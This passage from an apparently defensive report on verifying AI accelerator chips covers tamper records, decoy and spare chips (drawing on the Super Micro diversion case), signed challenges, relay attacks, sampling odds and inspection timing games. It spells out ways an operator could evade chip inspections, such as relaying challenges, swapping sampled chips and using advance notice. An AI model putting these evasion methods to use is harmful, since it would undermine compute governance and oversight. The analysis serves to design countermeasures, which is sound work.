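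Malware cannot erase itself without leaving a record, because the erasure also changes program memory. Reprogramming the device through a cable requires a restart, and RATA also records the time of every restart. A second version, which needs no clock, stores the first challenge that arrives after a change, so the verifier knows which two checks the change fell between.

According to *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024), RATA also cuts an attestation from about a second to 50 milliseconds on a small processor, because the device usually has to process only the recorded time instead of its entire program memory.

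For firmware, RATA's record gives inspectors of governed chips what they need, because an operator could never erase the evidence of a change, however rarely they visit. The design would need adapting for data-centre chips, which restart for many innocent reasons. Each restart would look like a change unless the operator could account for it. RATA also assumes that all code runs from a program memory of a few kilobytes. An accelerator loads new programs for every job, so the circuit could monitor only the firmware.

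### What a physical attacker does to the proofs

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues proved RATA secure and used a computer to verify that the circuit meets its specification. The proof holds even if the attacker controls all the device's software, but it assumes that the attacker cannot alter the hardware, change the read-only memory, induce faults or extract secrets through physical side channels. An operator with its own laboratory might do any of these. If it cut the connection that signals writes to the circuit, later writes would not change the recorded time. If it copied the device's key, it could forge an attestation showing any time it chose.

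The clock is another weak point in ERASMUS. Carpent and colleagues explain that malware able to turn the clock back could discard an incriminating measurement and have the device take a clean one for the same moment. They require a clock that nobody can change "by non-physical means", which offers no protection against an operator who can physically tamper with the device.

Recent work on AI hardware makes similar exclusions. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests to how an operator trained or used a language model on an Nvidia H100. The system slowed common operations by less than 11 per cent, but its threat model excludes physical attacks, including swapping the GPU.

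These designs still rule out the easiest way to tamper. If the firmware recorded every change, an operator could not alter the whole fleet over the network without leaving a trace. The operator would first have to open the chips one at a time to stop the recording.

### Samsung's warranty fuse

Samsung's *Hardware-Backed Security* describes a tamper record of this kind in Galaxy phones, a fuse called the Knox Warranty Bit. The phone blows the fuse when it detects unapproved software, such as an unsigned kernel (the core of the operating system), or finds that someone has switched off an important security feature. The fuse stays blown even if the owner reinstalls the approved software, and the phone can no longer use Samsung Pay or work profiles.

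The phone also uses the fuse's value when it decrypts its stored keys, so blowing the fuse makes those keys permanently unusable. The same design would suit a governed chip. A chip with a blown fuse could no longer sign with its registered key, so inspectors would not have to trust the chip's report about its fuse.

Phone owners have had years to look for ways around the fuse, and some have found them. In October 2017, Android Authority (2017) reported a method for installing modified software on American versions of the Galaxy Note 8 without blowing the fuse. Owners could also return to the original software at any time with the fuse still intact, so the tampering was fully reversible.

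Chao's 2020 conference talk, *Breaking Samsung's Root of Trust*, presented flaws in the start-up software of the Galaxy S10 and earlier phones. The flaws let an attacker with a cable replace the kernel after the phone had loaded the approved one. Samsung fixed the last of them in May 2020.

In July 2026, Android Authority's *This new app lets you root your Galaxy flagship without tripping Knox* described a free app that exploits a flaw in the running kernel. The app gives the owner full control of a Galaxy S25 Ultra without blowing the fuse, and restarting the phone ends that control and restores the phone. The flaw does not affect the newer Galaxy S26.

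All of these attacks kept the phone from detecting anything that would make it blow the fuse. None repaired a blown fuse, which Chao's slides describe as impossible to restore. Most of the people involved were hobbyists and independent researchers, so a state could presumably do at least as well against the equivalent software on an accelerator.

If RATA had watched only the stored software, it would also have missed the 2026 app, which changed the kernel in working memory. Restarting the phone would have updated the recorded time, but phones and accelerators restart routinely, so the new time would not by itself have indicated tampering. To expose this type of attack, the chip has to measure the software while it is running, at times the operator cannot predict.

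### Which records leave a trace, and against whom

A record makes reversible tampering detectable only if the operator cannot tamper without triggering an entry and cannot remove the entry afterwards. Fuses largely prevent removal. Ensuring that tampering triggers an entry is harder, and how well each record does this depends on what the operator can access.

| Record | Tampering that would leave a trace | How an operator could avoid it |
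|---|---|---|
| Tamper fuse | Starting unapproved firmware | Exploit a flaw the chip does not detect, or cut the fuse's voltage |
| Hash-chained log, newest hash held outside | Rewriting entries made before that hash left the site | Falsify the readings before the chip logs them |
| Log tied to a fuse counter | Restoring an old copy of the log | Stop the counter |
| Self-measurement at random times | Altered firmware that stays for hours | Copy the key or interfere with the clock |
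| Time of last change | Any change to stored firmware, even if reversed | Work only in running memory, or alter the recording circuit |

Random self-measurement and a record of the last change would together detect most tampering by a commercial operator that attacks only through software. Self-measurement catches programs that run for long periods in the memory it measures, and the record catches brief changes to stored firmware. To defeat the record, the operator would need a flaw in the recording circuit, which is small enough for designers to verify thoroughly.

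An operator with a workshop can tamper with the voltage source, the clock or the external memory. These components should therefore be inside the chip or under the same enclosure, so that reaching them destroys the chip's key. The log's trustworthiness then depends on how well the enclosure resists tampering.

A state can buy identical chips and practice tampering with them, blowing as many fuses as necessary while it learns to avoid blowing them. If it succeeds, the governed chips it tampers with will show intact fuses, unbroken logs and plausible readings. The records would still make each attempt riskier. A method that failed on one chip in 10,000 would leave that chip with a blown fuse that nobody could repair, and the operator would then have to hide the chip from inspectors.

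## Decoy and spare chips

Hiding an altered chip can be easier than restoring it. A hole in the silicon, a blown fuse or an erased key reveals the tampering only if an inspector examines that chip. An operator that can show the inspector other hardware can therefore use tampering methods that leave permanent marks.

Hiding chips also gives the operator more computing time than restoring them. The operator spends the tampering time, a, only once and never spends the restoration time, r. The altered chips can also keep working elsewhere during the inspection. In the earlier example, with inspections every 90 days, the operator would get 80 days of illicit use in the first interval and 90 in each later one, instead of 75 each time. Shortening the interval to a + r would not prevent this, because that limit works only if the altered chips themselves have to pass inspection.

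The operator can account for a missing chip in three ways.

| What inspectors are shown or told | What the operator needs | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy: a non-working or different device | A replica with the right label | Asking the device to sign or compute something |
| Spare: a genuine, untouched chip | One good chip for each altered chip that inspectors ask to see | Checking the chip's key against the register |
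| A report that the chip is lost or broken | A believable accident | Demanding the remains |

### The Super Micro case

American prosecutors have described the large-scale use of decoys in a smuggling case. In March 2026 they charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers: its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". The account below comes mainly from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarises the indictment and stresses that its contents are allegations.

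A company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025. It claimed to be the final user, but prosecutors allege that a shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China without the licence that American law requires. Servers worth about $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

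As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. The defendants allegedly responded by filling Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working replica servers. Auditors recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). If each represented an eight-GPU machine, a common configuration, the count covered nearly 17,000 chips.

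Chang allegedly backed up the replicas by arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping produce false leases, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* reports allegations that one auditor was being entertained at Company-1's expense during the audit while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the staged servers.

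Some of the same replicas were used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are at the location listed in the exporter's paperwork. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection, and reports that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant from Company-1's law firm.

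Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement 12 November and reports that it requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. His plea proves nothing against the other two men and does not establish every detail in the indictment.

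Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027. The investigation was still widening in December 2026, when a source told Reuters that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe* (2026).

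The case is about servers that went to the wrong country, and prosecutors don't accuse anyone of disabling a safeguard. Its main lesson for governed chips is that a decoy only has to pass the check it faces, so an empty metal case with the right sticker is enough if an auditor just counts boxes and reads stickers. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department require on-site audits, and prosecutors say the replicas were built to pass an on-site audit. The footage also shows the value of evidence from outside the hardware, since the stickers alone might not have exposed the replicas.

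An operator of governed chips would be harder to catch than Company-1 in one respect, because it would still have working chips to show inspectors. If it altered 100 chips in a fleet of 10,000, it would have 9,900 good ones on site. Company-1 had allegedly shipped the real servers away for good, so it had little working hardware to show, and switching on a few machines could have exposed the deception.

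### Checking a chip's identity

Labels are the weakest check because they identify only the surface they are stuck to. EconoTimes describes a separate prosecution in Houston, where Nvidia's markings on goods in a warehouse were allegedly replaced with those of an invented brand. Engraving the serial number on the metal would prevent someone from removing it with a hair dryer, but someone with an engraving machine could still forge it. A serial number that the chip reports electronically is little better if the operator controls the software that passes it on.

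A signed challenge, in which the chip signs a new random number with its registered key, detects any substitute that lacks that key. A dead replica cannot sign, and a genuine spare signs with its own key, which belongs to a different entry on the register. The check fails if the operator has copied the altered chip's key into the substitute.

A PUF makes copying harder. In one form of the check, the manufacturer sends thousands of inputs to the PUF before delivery and gives inspectors a secret list of the outputs. Inspectors use each input only once, because the operator could record the output and reuse it. Some designs are still predictable. Researchers have trained software on several thousand recorded outputs from such circuits and used it to predict the rest.

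Neither a signature nor a PUF shows that the device can do an accelerator's work. A small circuit board with the right key could sign as well as an H100. Inspectors could add a timed task that a real accelerator finishes in, say, ten seconds. A cheap processor with a hundredth of the speed would need about 17 minutes. Each chip should get a different task, because otherwise one real chip could supply the answer for every decoy. The inspectors' own trusted accelerator can compute all 10,000 answers before the visit in about 28 hours. The tasks should use whole numbers, so that rounding cannot make two genuine chips give different answers.

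They also need to give all the chips their tasks at once. If they test one chip at a time, a single real chip could do the tasks of any number of decoys in turn. Even a simultaneous test fails if the real chips can share the decoys' work. If 100 of the 10,000 chips are decoys, spreading their tasks evenly over the other 9,900 would add only a tenth of a second to the ten seconds each chip takes. Temperature alone probably makes real chips' times differ by more than that.

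A task that depends heavily on memory is harder to share between chips. An H100 can read its full 80 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds, whereas moving that much data over a 400-gigabit network link takes 1.6 seconds. If every step of the task uses the whole memory and needs the result of the previous step, chips helping over the network would fall behind immediately. Inspectors would still have to allow for newer hardware, because an undeclared chip with twice the speed and memory might compute the responses for two decoys.

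A timed computation proves that computing power is present but does not identify the chip that supplied it, so the chip should also sign the result with its registered key. An altered chip that still has its key and its speed will pass all of these checks. The checks force the operator to present the chip that the inspectors asked for, and the inspectors then have to examine its enclosure, silicon and records for signs of alteration.

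### Relaying the challenge to a real chip

A decoy without a key can pass a signed challenge by relaying it to the real chip. The decoy in the rack sends the inspector's random number over a network to the real chip, which may be in another building or country, and returns the chip's signature. Car thieves use a similar method when they pick up the signal of a key inside a house and relay it to the car outside. A PUF doesn't prevent this, because the real chip still has its original PUF and can produce the correct response. If the diverted servers in the Super Micro case had contained registered keys, replicas with a network connection could in principle have passed a challenge by relaying it to those servers.

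The forwarded message has to travel, so a limit on response time restricts how far away the real chip can be. The greatest possible distance is

d = c × (t − p) / 2

where c is the speed of light, t the time from question to answer and p the shortest time in which the chip could produce the answer. A chip 3,000 kilometres away adds at least 20 milliseconds, or about 30 over optical fibre. Inspectors standing beside the rack would notice that easily in a reply that normally takes five.

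Inspectors who time a chip's replies would not notice if the chip were in the next town. If the operator can speed up signing by one millisecond, it can hide a distance of up to 150 kilometres. Timing a computation makes the problem worse, because a 30-millisecond delay is hard to detect in a ten-second task. Inspectors should therefore time the identity check and the computation separately, or send fresh inputs throughout the computation and time each reply.

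Distance bounding, which Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed in 1993, is more precise. The verifier sends a rapid series of single bits, and the device answers each one almost instantly, then confirms the whole exchange with a slower signature. A relay that is too far away has to guess each bit before the real answer arrives, and its chance of guessing 20 in a row is about one in a million. If the answering circuit's delay is known to within 10 nanoseconds, the distance is known to within 1.5 metres. The circuit has to be part of the chip and respond without waiting for software, so inspectors could not add it to existing accelerators with an update.

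Cutting the relay's connection is simpler for existing chips. Inspectors can take the chip out of its rack, put it in a test server they brought, and send the challenge inside a shielded box with its own power supply. At ten minutes per chip, five teams could test 300 chips in ten hours. This method also rules out a relay to a real chip in the next room, which a time limit might miss. It does not detect a decoy that holds a copied key and can answer alone.

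### How many chips to examine

The earlier figure of 95 per cent is the chance that a random sample of 300 chips from a fleet of 10,000 includes at least one of the 100 altered chips. The chance that the first chip inspectors pick is unaltered is 9,900 in 10,000. If it is, the chance that the second is also unaltered is 9,899 in 9,999, and so on. The product of all 300 fractions, about 4.7 per cent, is the chance that the sample misses every altered chip.

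The result depends strongly on how many chips the operator has altered.

| Altered chips in a fleet of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,590 |
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 29 |

The number of chips inspectors need to sample depends much more on the share of the fleet that is altered than on the fleet's size. If 1 per cent of a large fleet is altered, a sample of about 300 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one, whether the fleet has 10,000 chips or a million. But if an operator alters only 100 of its 100,000 chips, or 0.1 per cent, inspectors would need to sample nearly 3,000 for the same chance.

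These figures assume that inspectors pick chips one by one and recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, the 95 per cent falls to 78 per cent. Removing 38 whole servers of eight chips each would be more convenient and would give a sample of 304 chips. But if the operator has put its altered chips together in 13 servers, the chance that the sample includes any of those servers is only about 33 per cent. An operator that wants to train a model on its altered chips has a good reason to keep them together, so inspectors should pick chips from as many servers as they can.

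These detection odds hold only if the operator can't swap chips after it learns which ones the inspectors have picked. A sample of 300 contains three of the 100 altered chips on average, and the operator has to replace only those. Eight good substitutes would be enough more than 99 per cent of the time. Even if the operator replaces only nine in ten of the altered chips in the sample before inspectors reach them, the inspectors' chance of finding one drops from 95 to about 26 per cent.

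The operator may have plenty of time for this. Five teams would need about two and a half working days to look under 300 heat sinks, so if inspectors hand over the whole list on arrival, some of the listed chips will sit unwatched in their racks for two nights. Inspectors can prevent this by drawing each chip only when a team is ready to inspect it. The draw should be visibly random, perhaps using dice thrown in front of both parties, so that the operator cannot complain that inspectors are choosing machines for the secrets they hold.

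Whether a spare chip helps the operator also depends on how inspectors specify the chip they want to check. If they ask for whatever is in the fourth slot of rack 12, any genuine governed chip will satisfy them, so the operator can put an unaltered spare there. A spare is useless when inspectors ask for a particular chip on the register and make it sign a challenge. The operator then has to produce the altered chip, relay the challenge to it, or explain why it is missing.

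### Freezing movement

An agreement can forbid the operator to move any chip from the moment it learns where an inspection will take place. This freeze would disrupt little, because chips could continue to compute and only repairs would have to wait. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year, about four of 10,000 would fail during a three-day inspection. The freeze has to start before the inspectors announce their sample, and it does nothing about chips the operator moved before it began.

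The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, in force from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, used both a register and a freeze. Each country put a unique serial number on every long-range missile and heavy bomber the treaty covered. The two sides exchanged lists of these numbers and notified each other when a missile moved or changed status. Inspectors could then compare the number on a missile with the list. Once inspectors named the base they wanted to visit, the host had an hour to stop moving missiles and any vehicles or containers large enough to hide one. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic halted them in 2020, and inspections never resumed.

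The treaty could rely on plain serial numbers because missiles were hard to substitute. Each side had only several hundred, a convincing replica would be many metres long, and satellites watched the bases. A governed chip fits in a rucksack, so a rule against moving containers large enough to hold one would cover every toolbox and laptop bag on the site. Inspectors would instead have to watch the doors and search everything that left. Chips also need stronger identifiers than missiles did, because a sticker is easy to move from one chip to another.

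A freeze at one site does not stop an operator from using chips at another. Suppose an operator has registered 2,000 chips at each of five sites but sent 500 of the 10,000 abroad. If inspectors visit the sites on different days and count only labels, the operator can move 500 chips from each inspected site to the next one on the route and change their labels on the way. Every site will then appear to have 2,000 chips. Counting all five sites at once would find only 9,500 in total. Two inspectors at each site might be enough for this if they used signed challenges, which the chips could answer in seconds.

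Signed challenges make double counting difficult even when the visits are on different days, because each key can fill only one entry on the register. But if inspectors examine only a sample at each site, the freeze on moving chips still needs to cover all five sites. Otherwise the operator could move an altered chip out of a site before the inspectors arrived and into one they had already left. Inspectors would prevent this by drawing a single sample from the whole register at the start and keeping the freeze in place at every site until they had seen every chip in the sample.

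### Chips that are lost or broken

Once decoys and spares can't fool inspectors, the operator can only claim that a missing chip no longer exists. Requiring it to keep failed chips for inspectors makes this claim harder to use. An agreement could also require the operator to report each failure within about a day, so that it can't wait to see which chips are sampled before claiming that some have failed. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year, the chance that three or more of 300 sampled chips really fail on the day of the draw is about one in 90,000.

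A dead chip cannot sign a challenge, so inspectors would have to identify it by its silicon. They could compare it with the infrared picture taken before it entered service and look for holes or edits at the same time. They could also cut it open, which they would hesitate to do to a working chip.

The operator could destroy an altered chip beyond recognition. Each chip destroyed would cost it roughly $45,000 to $53,000 at the Chinese black-market prices mentioned earlier, or about $5 million for 100. A state might gladly pay that to hide a finished training run. However, ordinary faults rarely leave a chip unidentifiable, so an agreement could allow a few such losses a year and treat any more as violations. Thefts and fires would need the same limit, since otherwise the operator could report the whole batch stolen.

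## When inspectors come and how much warning they give

Restored chips, decoys and spares help an operator only if they are in place when inspectors arrive. This is easy to arrange if the operator knows the inspection date. Otherwise, the operator risks being caught on any day when an inspection could find something wrong.

### Inspections without a timetable

Suppose inspectors decide at random each morning whether to visit the site, with a 1 in 90 chance of going that day. They will come every 90 days on average, as often as under the fixed schedule in the earlier examples. But the chance of a visit today is the same whether the last one was yesterday or three months ago. Mathematicians call such timing memoryless.

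The operator's exposure, E, is the time during which an arriving inspector would find something wrong. If M is the average interval between inspections, the chance that nobody comes during that time is

exp(−E/M)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

In the earlier example, the operator spent 10 days tampering with its fleet, 75 days using it and 5 days restoring it. All 90 days count as exposure, so its chance of completing one cycle is exp(−1), or 0.37, and its chance of completing four is exp(−4), or 0.02. Under the fixed schedule, it would have completed all four undetected.

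Splitting up the exposure does not help the operator. Each of two 45-day stretches has a 0.61 chance of escaping inspection, so the chance that both escape is 0.61 × 0.61, or 0.37, the same as for a single 90-day stretch. In practice, splitting lowers the chance of escape, because each stretch needs its own tampering and restoration. Getting 75 days of use in two stretches would expose the operator for 105 days and reduce its chance of escape to 0.31.

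Short violations are much safer for the operator than long ones. The table assumes that inspectors who arrive during the exposure always notice the tampering. The last column uses the condition for deterrence, p × C > G, to show how many times larger than the gain the penalty has to be.

| Violation by the whole fleet | Exposure | Chance of escape | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four 90-day cycles | 360 days | 0.02 | 1.02 times the gain |
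| One 90-day cycle | 90 days | 0.37 | 1.6 times |
| 10^25 operations, altering each chip by hand | 44 days | 0.61 | 2.6 times |
| 10^25 operations, attacking over the network | 31 days | 0.71 | 3.4 times |
| One day of fine-tuning, attacking over the network | 3 days | 0.97 | 30 times |

Random timing is therefore a good defence against long training runs and a poor one against brief misuse.

### How much illicit use to expect

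An operator might also leave its chips altered and carry on until inspectors catch it. It has an exp(−10/90) chance, or about 0.89, of finishing the ten days of tampering. From then on the average wait for an inspector is 90 days, however long ago the last one came. The expected illicit use is

M × exp(−a/M)

or about 80 days in total. This is close to the 80 days that a fixed schedule allows when tampering leaves a lasting trace. Random timing gives roughly the same protection without the trace, as long as inspectors who arrive during the violation recognise it.

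If each inspection has only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the tampering, inspections that would detect it come every 180 days on average. The expected period of use rises to 180 × exp(−10/180), or about 170 days. In that time, the fleet of 10,000 chips could perform about 6×10^25 operations, compared with 2.8×10^25 when detection is certain. Restoring the chips occasionally would not raise either total, because the operator would risk detection again whenever it resumed tampering.

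These are averages, whereas the 80 days under a fixed schedule were a maximum. With memoryless timing, there is a 14 per cent chance that no inspector comes for 180 days. The parties could agree to cap the interval between visits at 180 days, which would require about 16 per cent more visits. The operator could then prepare for a visit on the last permitted day, but it would still have faced the usual risk of a surprise visit on every earlier day.

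A minimum interval between inspections would do more harm. Suppose inspectors promise not to return within 20 days of a visit, and an attack over the network takes a day to install and a day to remove. The operator gets 18 days of use after each visit with no risk. With four visits a year, this adds up to over 70 days of use, or about 2.5×10^25 operations.

An annual quota causes a similar problem. If the agreement allowed only four visits a year, memoryless draws would use them up early in about 58 per cent of years, and the operator would then know that no inspector could come until January. A quota of eight would run out in about 5 per cent of years.

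### Notice time

None of these results holds if the operator has time to restore its chips after learning that inspectors are coming. Notice time is the time between the operator learning of an inspection and inspectors reaching the chips. If it is at least as long as the restoration time r, the operator can use altered chips until the warning comes and still pass the inspection.

Random timing then gains the inspectors nothing. With five days' notice and five days needed for restoration, the operator's average use per interval is

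M × exp(−(a + r)/M)

or 76 days. The fixed schedule allowed it 75.

If notice is even slightly shorter than r, it is much less useful to the operator. If the operator restores 2,000 chips a day, four days' notice leaves 2,000 of its 10,000 chips altered, and a random sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one of them. Even an hour too little would leave about 83 chips altered, and the sample would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. Inspectors can therefore give some notice, but they need to know roughly how fast the operator can work.

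| Tampering | Restoration time | Can a week's notice hide it? | A day's? | Two hours'? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ion-beam edits to the whole fleet | About a month | No | No | No |
| Altered boards, with 200 workstations | 5 days | Yes | No | No |
| Firmware changed over the network | A day, perhaps much less | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Unprotected program, with a copied attestation key | Seconds or minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

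The warning period begins when anything reveals a coming visit, even without an official announcement. A visa application for a named inspector, a flight booking or a hotel reservation may reveal one. According to NNSA's *Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement (CSA) with Modified Small Quantities Protocol (mSQP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the American agency responsible for nuclear security, states must issue inspectors' visas "in a timely manner", and those with little nuclear material usually get at least a week's notice. Inspections in states with nuclear facilities may be scheduled, at short notice or unannounced, according to the US Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Safeguards Basics*.

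Delay at the gate adds to the warning time. A safety briefing, a search of the inspectors' equipment and a wait for an escort could easily take an hour, and none of them is suspicious in itself. An agreement should therefore limit the time between inspectors reaching the gate and reaching the racks, and treat a longer delay as a violation.

No practical limit on advance notice would be short enough to catch the tampering in the last row of the table. A guard could phone the control room while checking passports, and someone there could stop the program before the inspectors got inside. To detect that kind of tampering, inspectors need a record of what the chip was doing before they reached the gate.

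### Games between an inspector and an operator

Mathematicians have studied the timing of inspections since at least 1961, when Cyrus Derman looked for the best times to check a machine that might have failed unnoticed. Harvey Diamond's 1982 work treated the failure as the act of an opponent who wants it to go undetected for as long as possible. The inspector tries to keep the expected delay before detection short, even against the opponent's best choice. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) sets out this theory for nuclear safeguards.

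In Diamond's game, a thorough inspection at the start and end of the year is certain to find any violation, and the inspector may add one surprise visit between them. The operator chooses when to start its violation without seeing whether the visit has taken place. The inspector's best method is to pick a random number U between 0 and 1 and inspect at

t = t₀ × (1 − exp(−U))

where t₀ is the length of the year. The visit then falls somewhere in the first 231 days. Whenever the operator starts in that period, the expected delay before discovery is t₀/e, or 134 days. If it starts later, the inspection at the end of the year comes sooner than that.

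*Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) extends Diamond's single-inspection model to inspections that can miss a violation. According to a formula in Avenhaus and Krieger's book, the expected delay before detection rises from 134 to 221 days if the surprise visit has a 50 per cent chance of missing the violation.

The best timing changes if the operator can see each inspection before deciding whether to start tampering. The operator will want to start just after inspectors leave, so the inspector should space the visits evenly. Avenhaus and Krieger show that the inspector can even announce the dates in advance.

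| Visits during the year | Expected delay, operator cannot see visits | Expected delay, operator sees visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 days | 183 days |
| 2 | 78 days | 122 days |
| 3 | 55 days | 91 days |

Announcing the dates does no harm in this game because the operator cannot undo a violation once it has started, and can only wait for an inspection to find it. If an operator of governed chips knew the dates and could restore its chips in time, the expected delay before detection would be infinite. The theorem that supports a published timetable therefore does not apply to reversible tampering. Avenhaus himself has used inspections over time to illustrate how sensitive the best strategy is to its assumptions.

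Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, analysed a version in which both sides make a new decision after each inspection and the operator may choose to obey the rules. As Avenhaus and Krieger present it, the operator gains a fixed amount for each day its violation goes undetected and pays a penalty when the inspector discovers it. Without false alarms, it obeys if the penalty exceeds the daily gain multiplied by

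t₀ / (1 + k(1 − β))

where k is the number of visits during the year and β the chance that each of them misses a violation. With three visits and a β of 50 per cent, the result is 146 days, so the penalty has to be worth more than 146 days of illicit use. False alarms cost both sides something, but Avenhaus and Krieger conclude in a closely related game that planners can ignore them when choosing dates.

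This is a useful way to set a penalty, but only for tampering that leaves a trace until the next visit.

### FlipIt

A game from computer security is closer to the problem of reversible tampering. In *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either can seize it at any moment, but each move carries a fixed penalty. Neither can see who holds it without making a move, so an attacker may have control for a long time before the defender finds out.

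If the defender moves at regular intervals and the attacker can learn when the last move took place, the attacker does best by moving immediately after each of the defender's moves, which gives it control almost all the time. A defender with memoryless timing removes this advantage, because the attacker can't predict the next move from the time of the last one. The attacker can then do no better than move at regular intervals, or give up if the defender moves often enough.

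van Dijk and colleagues also found a case in which regular timing is best. If the attacker receives no information during the game, a defender should move at equal intervals from a random starting point. This would be bad advice for inspectors, because an operator always knows when inspectors have visited its building.

Regular moves by the defender can also work against a well-informed attacker if they are frequent enough that each attack costs more than it yields. This might apply to chips if each round of tampering required expensive ion-beam work, but it would not apply to a copied key, which costs almost nothing to reuse.

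One of the game's suggested applications closely resembles an inspection agreement. A cloud company promises to keep a customer's files in fast storage, but moves them to cheaper storage between audits and has to put them back when the customer checks. Unlike in the chip problem, moves in the basic game take no time and the attacker is not penalized when the defender retakes control. *FlipThem*, a later paper about attacks on several resources at once, describes a variant by Aron Laszka and colleagues in which attacks take time and the attacker can see the defender's moves.

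In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues found that the defender did better still by waiting a fixed time after each move before returning to memoryless timing. Its benefit rose by 15 to 140 per cent, partly because it moved less often. Inspectors should be wary of copying this, because an operator can tamper with its chips during the wait and restore them before it ends. In FlipIt, an attacker who moves during the wait still loses control at the defender's next move.

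### Timeliness in nuclear inspections

The IAEA relies on "the risk of early detection" to deter misuse. Its timeliness goals for detection are one month for unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work before it could be used in a weapon. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency uses these goals to decide how often to inspect.

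The goals broadly follow the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. Estimates of this time assume that the state has planned the whole sequence in advance, and estimates of the tampering time for chips should similarly assume a practised team.

The equivalent for governed chips would be the time a fleet needs to complete a forbidden training run. If the limit were 10^25 operations, 10,000 chips would need 29 days and 100,000 chips would need three. A single goal for all sites would therefore be too strict for small data centres or too lax for large ones. The goal would also have to shorten as chips got faster.

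The IAEA uses surprise inspections where a regular schedule would leave gaps. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Uranium Enrichment Safeguards* lists short-notice random inspections, unannounced access to centrifuge halls and swipe samples as ways to check that an enrichment plant is doing nothing undeclared. At some plants that handle low-enriched uranium, the operator also enters each day's receipts and shipments in a sealed computer, known as a mailbox, before it knows whether inspectors will come, so it cannot adjust its account to fit the inspection. Operators of governed chips could similarly send off the latest hash of each chip's log every day.

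The rules for inspecting centrifuge halls came out of the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, a negotiation in the early 1980s between two inspectorates and countries that had centrifuge technology. A plant that makes reactor fuel can make weapons material if its owner rearranges the pipes between the centrifuges. So inspectors wanted to see the pipes, but the owners wanted to keep the design of their centrifuges secret.

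*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), an American contribution to the project, considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures for a plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Access to the floor of the hall offered the most information about possible cheating but also exposed the most technology. The preliminary estimate was that inspectors carrying their own instruments would need to go in between once a week and once a month. If they could leave instruments in place, a visit every three months to a year might be enough. The right frequency depended partly on how long inspectors had to wait for access.

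The project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may ask to enter a centrifuge hall without warning a limited number of times a year, and the operator must let them in within two hours. The negotiators weighed this delay against the time an operator would need to hide a change to the pipes. Two hours gives the operator enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not to rebuild the pipes.

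The same reasoning applies to governed chips, but it is less reassuring there. Two hours' notice would be much too short to restore thousands of altered boards, but plenty of time to stop a program. The centrifuge rule works because the most worrying violation is slow to reverse, and designers of governed chips would have to make tampering with their safeguards slow to reverse as well.

### Twenty-four days in Iran

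The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers led to a public dispute about how much notice inspectors should give. Inspectors had regular access to Iran's declared nuclear sites, but the deal set out a longer procedure for suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. After the IAEA asked for access, it and Iran had 14 days to agree. If they failed, a commission of the deal's members had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran then had three days to comply.

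Supporters of the deal argued that 24 days was too short to remove every trace of uranium. They pointed to Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had secretly tested centrifuges. For months in 2003, Iran put off the IAEA's request to take samples there and renovated the building in the meantime. When inspectors took samples that August, they still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran later admitted the tests.

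Critics replied that much of the work on a bomb, including computer modelling and some explosives tests, involves no uranium. Twenty-four days might be enough to remove the equipment for that work. They could also point to Lavizan-Shian, a site in Tehran that Iran razed before inspectors took samples in 2004. The samples showed no nuclear material, but the IAEA noted that the demolition would have made any such material very hard to detect.

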